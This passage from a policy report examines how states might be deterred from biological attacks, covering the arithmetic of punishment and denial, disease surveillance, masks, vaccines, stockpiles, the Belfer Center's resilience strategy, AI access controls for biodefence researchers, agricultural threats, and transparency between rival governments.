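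Threats are weakest against covert killing, which was a main aim of some past programmes, such as South Africa's. Russia was punished for the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, but Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent of the same family two years later. Suppose a killing is 90% likely to succeed and success is worth only 4 to the government that orders it, for an expected gain of 3.6. If the chance of attribution (a) is 0.9, the chance of a response (r) is 0.5 and the usual penalty is 5, the expected penalty is 2.25. Perfect attribution would raise that only to 2.5, so better forensic science could not deter the killing unless other governments also responded more often or more harshly.

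## Deterring states by making attacks fail

To carry out a threat of punishment, a government must first know who attacked, and investigators may take years to find out. Deterrence by denial avoids this problem because it depends on defences such as masks and vaccines, which protect people equally well whether a disease came from a rival government, a terrorist group or an animal market.

### How defences change the calculation

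In the earlier example, the threat failed because the attacker's expected gain of 15, from an even chance (q = 0.5) of a success worth 30, exceeded the expected penalty of 10.8. If better defences cut q to 0.3, the expected gain falls to 9 and the same threat is enough to deter the attacker, without better tracing of attacks or a promise of harsher retaliation.

Several modest defences could achieve this together. If three independent defences each cut the attacker's chance of success by 16%, q falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.84³, or about 0.3. Real defences are not fully independent, because a shortage of money or nurses weakens several at once.

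Denial is harder against an attacker who is certain it will never be identified. The expected penalty is then zero, which leaves only the attack's other downsides for the attacker, such as the expense of the programme and the danger to its own people. If these total 3, defences alone would have to push q below 0.1 to deter the attack. Defences still save lives without attribution, but they deter much more when the attacker sees some risk of being caught.

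The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) quotes a US intelligence warning that advances in biotechnology could enable novel biological threats. Respirators, filtered air and hospital oxygen would help even against an agent nobody foresaw, because they work against many different diseases. Vaccines and most laboratory tests work only against particular diseases.

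### Early detection

Many health systems notice an outbreak only when enough sick people see a doctor. The Belfer Center describes how this approach failed in early 2020, when COVID-19 reached the United States during flu season and the first patients seemed to have flu. American laboratories could have tested for the new virus, but federal rules stopped them from using their own tests on patients until late February. South Korea, which found its first case on the same day as the United States, had arranged emergency approval of tests in advance and was soon testing about 20,000 people a day.

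Sewage can give earlier warning because infected people shed a virus's genetic material into it. Studies during the pandemic found the COVID-19 virus in wastewater four to seven days before a surge in cases. If cases double every week, a government that acts seven days sooner faces an outbreak half the size. According to the Belfer Center, the US government spent about $500 million between 2021 and 2024 on a wastewater network that covered some 47% of the population, or roughly $3 per person covered. By July 2026 coverage was about 42%. The network has never had permanent funding, and it mostly looks for known pathogens.

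BioWatch, which has sampled the air in American cities since 2003, also tests for known agents. It has about 600 collectors, and officials need 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures an agent to decide whether it threatens public health. The Belfer Center wants wastewater sites to switch within five years to metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect an unfamiliar organism. Such sequencing costs much more than testing for listed pathogens.

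Even a good national network gives little warning of a disease spreading abroad if the government there does not report it. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, which disrupted its usual channels for international outbreak data. The Belfer Center proposes bilateral agreements to share genetic data as a partial replacement. It also warns that American agencies lack common plans for novel threats, so they could lose the days gained by early detection arguing over who may see the data and who makes the decisions.

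### Masks and clean air

A well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles of any kind, so it can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. But in March 2020 the US health department said its emergency stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks a severe pandemic could require. It would be easier to stock enough reusable respirators with replaceable filters. At an assumed price of $30 each, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. The Belfer Center recommends reusable equipment, factories at home and in allied countries, and better management of stocks that expire. Masks do not help people who refuse to wear them or do not yet know there is an outbreak.

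Clean indoor air protects people who are unaware of any danger. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied rooms, through ventilation, filters or both. In a simple model of a room with evenly mixed air, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the rate of air changes, so raising the rate from one to five an hour cuts the concentration by 80%. The real improvement would be somewhat smaller, because some virus settles or becomes inactive anyway.

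The American recommendation is voluntary, and refitting a country's schools, offices and stations would take years. Clean air also does little to protect people talking face to face or to stop diseases that spread through food or insects. But it reduces colds and flu every winter, so a government doesn't have to justify the whole cost by the risk of an attack.

### Vaccines and treatments

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 327 days later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut this to about 100 days for the next new pathogen, but nobody has yet managed it. If cases doubled every week, they would grow about 20,000-fold in those 100 days, so masks, clean air and isolation have to limit the spread until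 a vaccine arrives.

Companies designed COVID-19 vaccines in days and regulators approved them in months, but manufacturing enough for the whole United States took about a year longer, according to the Belfer Center. The center calls for steady investment in vaccine technologies, including mRNA, that scientists can quickly adapt to a new pathogen. American policy has been inconsistent. In August 2025 the health department began cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, while in 2026 the State Department committed $50 million to CEPI for work on Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease.

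Doctors also need to find out quickly which treatments work. The Belfer Center reports that at the height of the pandemic, fewer than 1% of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the United States were in randomised trials, and that many American trials were too small to show whether a treatment worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which ran inside the National Health Service, took a median of eight days to get approval to enrol patients, compared with 115 days across European countries. Its evidence on steroids changed treatment within weeks. The Center proposes a permanent American authority to choose priority trials in an emergency, and a research fund that would release money automatically. If several new diseases appeared at once, the responses to them would compete for the same laboratories, factories and patients.

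### Stockpiles and reserve factories

Stockpiles work best against diseases that planners expect. The United States, for example, says it holds enough smallpox vaccine for its entire population, which makes smallpox a less promising weapon against Americans. A stockpile may contain nothing useful against a new agent. Even the right medicine has to reach the people who need it, so the Belfer Center wants Congress to pay for regional distribution centres, contracts signed in advance and a national system for tracking deliveries.

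For products that don't exist yet, it proposes a reserve of private capacity. Companies would promise the government the use of perhaps 10% of their laboratories, computers and production lines in an emergency, in return for guaranteed business in normal times. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines have promised aircraft to the armed forces since 1951. The government has called on the fleet only three times. Participants received $2.1 billion in government contracts in 2023 and $736.5 million in 2024, but for flights the armed forces needed anyway. A vaccine reserve might be harder to sustain, because the government has less everyday use for emergency production.

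A state that carries out a biological attack might also supply the medicines needed to respond to it. According to the Belfer Center, about 80% of the active ingredients in American medicines come from abroad, many of them directly or indirectly from China. India supplies many finished drugs but buys much of its raw material from China. In a conflict, a supplier government could withhold the antibiotics and sedatives that hospitals need to treat the victims. Moving production home or to allies would reduce that risk but raise the price of ordinary medicines.

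### Hospitals and essential services

The United States has roughly 900,000 staffed hospital beds, most of them occupied on a normal day. If one American in 100, or about 3.4 million people, each needed a week of hospital care in the same month, they would fill about 800,000 beds at a time. Hospitals can postpone operations and put beds in corridors, but they cannot quickly train intensive-care nurses, and some of their staff would be ill too.

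The Belfer Center suggests emergency teams, modelled on those the US Department of Energy keeps for nuclear incidents, which would bring diagnostic equipment and specialists to the site of an outbreak. Neighbouring regions can send help in a local emergency, but few would have staff to spare in a national epidemic. Power stations, water companies and food distributors would also be short of staff, since their workers have to turn up in person. Giving those workers respirators before an outbreak might do more to keep a country running than any medicine that arrived months later.

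### The Belfer Center's case for resilience

The Belfer Center combines these defences into a strategy it calls deterrence by resilience. Its August 2026 report argues that denial and punishment are no longer enough, because biotechnology and AI have made biological attacks easier to prepare than to stop. It recommends that the United States also aim to limit the damage from an attack and recover quickly, so that an adversary doubts it would gain anything. The Center applies this strategy to states, arguing that measures such as DNA screening may stop weaker groups but not a government programme.

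The report's main recommendations follow the course of an attack. To prevent one, Congress would require safety tests for advanced AI models with biological capabilities and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. To detect one, it would create a trust fund for disease monitoring, so that funding no longer lapses between crises. Better forensic tools would help trace the attacker, and the reserve of private companies and the emergency trials authority would speed up the response. For longer-term recovery, the Center proposes subsidies for American drug manufacturing and a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience with its own computers and biological data.

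The Center defines denial to include stopping an adversary from achieving its aims, so much of what it calls resilience also counts as denial. Its more distinctive point, about recovery, is that an attack might make many people ill and still fail politically if the country continues to function.

The strategy assumes that the attacker weighs likely gains and losses and wants some strategic advantage. This is plausible for most governments, but less so for a terrorist group that wants deaths for their own sake or a ruler who expects to be overthrown. It also assumes that Congress will pay for defences year after year, although the Belfer Center itself describes a long pattern of raising spending after a crisis and cutting it soon afterwards. And it relies on American companies staying at the forefront of biotechnology, which is partly why so many of its recommendations would help the industry.

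Little historical evidence shows that such defences deter attacks, and Iraq's restraint in 1991 had several possible causes. Better American defences might also lead an attacker to target a less protected ally. The Belfer Center partly addresses this by proposing that development banks help finance regional factories abroad for vaccines and equipment.

### How AI helps defenders, and how restrictions can hinder them

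Metagenomic sequencing produces far more data than people can read. AI can learn what a city's sewage normally contains and flag anything unusual. The Belfer Center would require a person to check each flag before anyone took serious action. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme, citing AI's uses in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. An American competition for AI that finds biological threats in environmental data offers prizes of up to $999,990, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

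AI may do less to speed up vaccines than its success in protein design suggests. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within three days of seeing the genome. If AI had done that work instantly, it would have saved three days out of 327. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time, and physical work similarly limits what AI can do for a weapons programme. AI might save more time by helping scientists prepare vaccines for neglected families of viruses before an outbreak, or by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials.

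Defenders need many of the same models and data that a weapons programme would want. Filters meant to stop someone with hostile aims may therefore also block a scientist who studies how a virus escapes immunity to improve a vaccine. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, it gave scientists only limited access through a website. Researchers protested because they could not run or adapt the model themselves. According to the Belfer Center, the company released the code within six months and offered the model's parameters to academics on request.

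The Center would give vetted researchers access and keep controls on everyone else. It wants fast approval for accredited academic, medical and public-interest scientists, and a secure government service where developers could host risky biological tools and monitor their use. It also cites a proposal in *Science* for five levels of access to biological data. Most data would remain open, but scientists could analyse the most sensitive data only inside a secure system, without downloading it.

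Governments would have to approve these scientists before an emergency. If cases double every week, a two-week wait for permission means four times as many patients. Vetting also favours well-known institutions, so a small laboratory in a poor country might lose access even though a new disease could appear there first.

### Assassination and attacks on food

These defences protect populations, so they do little for one person a security service wants to kill. Sewage monitoring does not detect a single poisoning, and the victim has no reason to wear a mask. Good medical care can still save the target. Alexei Navalny survived a nerve-agent poisoning in 2020 after treatment in Omsk and Berlin, and Sergei and Yulia Skripal survived the Salisbury attack. Navalny could not count on such care in the Russian prison where he died in 2024, because the state suspected of poisoning him ran the prison.

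Most of these defences do not protect against attacks on farming either. The Belfer Center cites estimates that natural outbreaks of wheat stem rust, a fungus, already destroy 5.5 million tonnes of wheat a year, under 1% of the world harvest, and that rice blast destroys enough rice to feed 60 million people. It considers agriculture the most underappreciated of the three threats it examines in detail. Governments can monitor fields, breed resistant varieties and encourage farmers to grow a wider range of crops, but a new variety takes years to develop. AI does not yet give attackers or defenders much help in agriculture, because developers have trained most biological models on human and bacterial data.

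An attacker could also do economic damage without destroying much food. An apparently accidental outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2001 led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost about £8 billion. Other countries often ban imports as soon as a government reports such a disease, so early detection can cause some of the loss it is meant to prevent. Trading partners can limit this by agreeing in advance to ban products only from the affected region. Farmers are also more likely to report the first sick animal if they expect compensation for those slaughtered.

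### When defence looks like offence

Some biodefence research requires scientists to study dangerous agents and imagine how an enemy might use them. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Officials said the projects were defensive and used no dangerous agents. But the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective purposes mentions only agents and toxins, not delivery devices, so some lawyers doubted that the bomblet was legal. The United States had not listed the projects in its annual treaty declarations, and it had rejected the inspection protocol six weeks before the article appeared.

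Inspectors who found the same things in Iraq would have treated them as evidence of a weapons programme. American officials knew their own intentions, but a Russian or Chinese analyst would have had to infer them. The Belfer Center's proposed institute could raise similar suspicions. Alongside the institute's open work, government laboratories and cleared companies would secretly study high-risk pathogens and harmful designs, partly to measure what AI models can do. There are good reasons to keep the results secret, but the State Department cites secrecy about military laboratories as a reason to suspect Russia.

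Strong public defences may also worry a rival. A country that can quickly vaccinate its population has less to fear from a disease it releases itself, so a rival may wonder whether the vaccines are meant for defence or to prepare for an attack. Clean air, disease monitoring and hospital beds cause less alarm, because they have obvious everyday uses and require no work on weapons. A government that wants to deter attacks without frightening its rivals could start with these.

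### Opening biodefence to outsiders

The Belfer Center suggests that the United States base its annual treaty declarations on the rules for its new institute, including review boards for dual-use research. It hopes this would press China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to be equally open. A declaration could give a project's location, budget and purpose while withholding dangerous results. If the United States had done this before September 2001, the newspaper report would have been less damaging, though other governments might still have objected to the bomblet.

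The Center also recommends regular talks between American and Chinese officials, scientists and companies on laboratory safety, DNA screening and safeguards for biological AI. The two sides would agree on how to contact each other about an unusual outbreak or research breakthrough so that neither mistook it for an attack. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could carry some of these messages. The Belfer Center wants the US government to publish its criteria for making domestic disease-monitoring data secret and let an independent body review its secrecy decisions.

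Some countries have gone further and invited foreign experts into their laboratories. Russia had accused the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, of weapons work. In 2018 Georgia let experts from 17 countries visit it, and they found nothing to support the accusation. Russia declined to take part and kept making the accusation. Such visits cannot persuade a government that gains from the suspicion, but this one gave the other countries first-hand evidence to weigh against Russia's claims.
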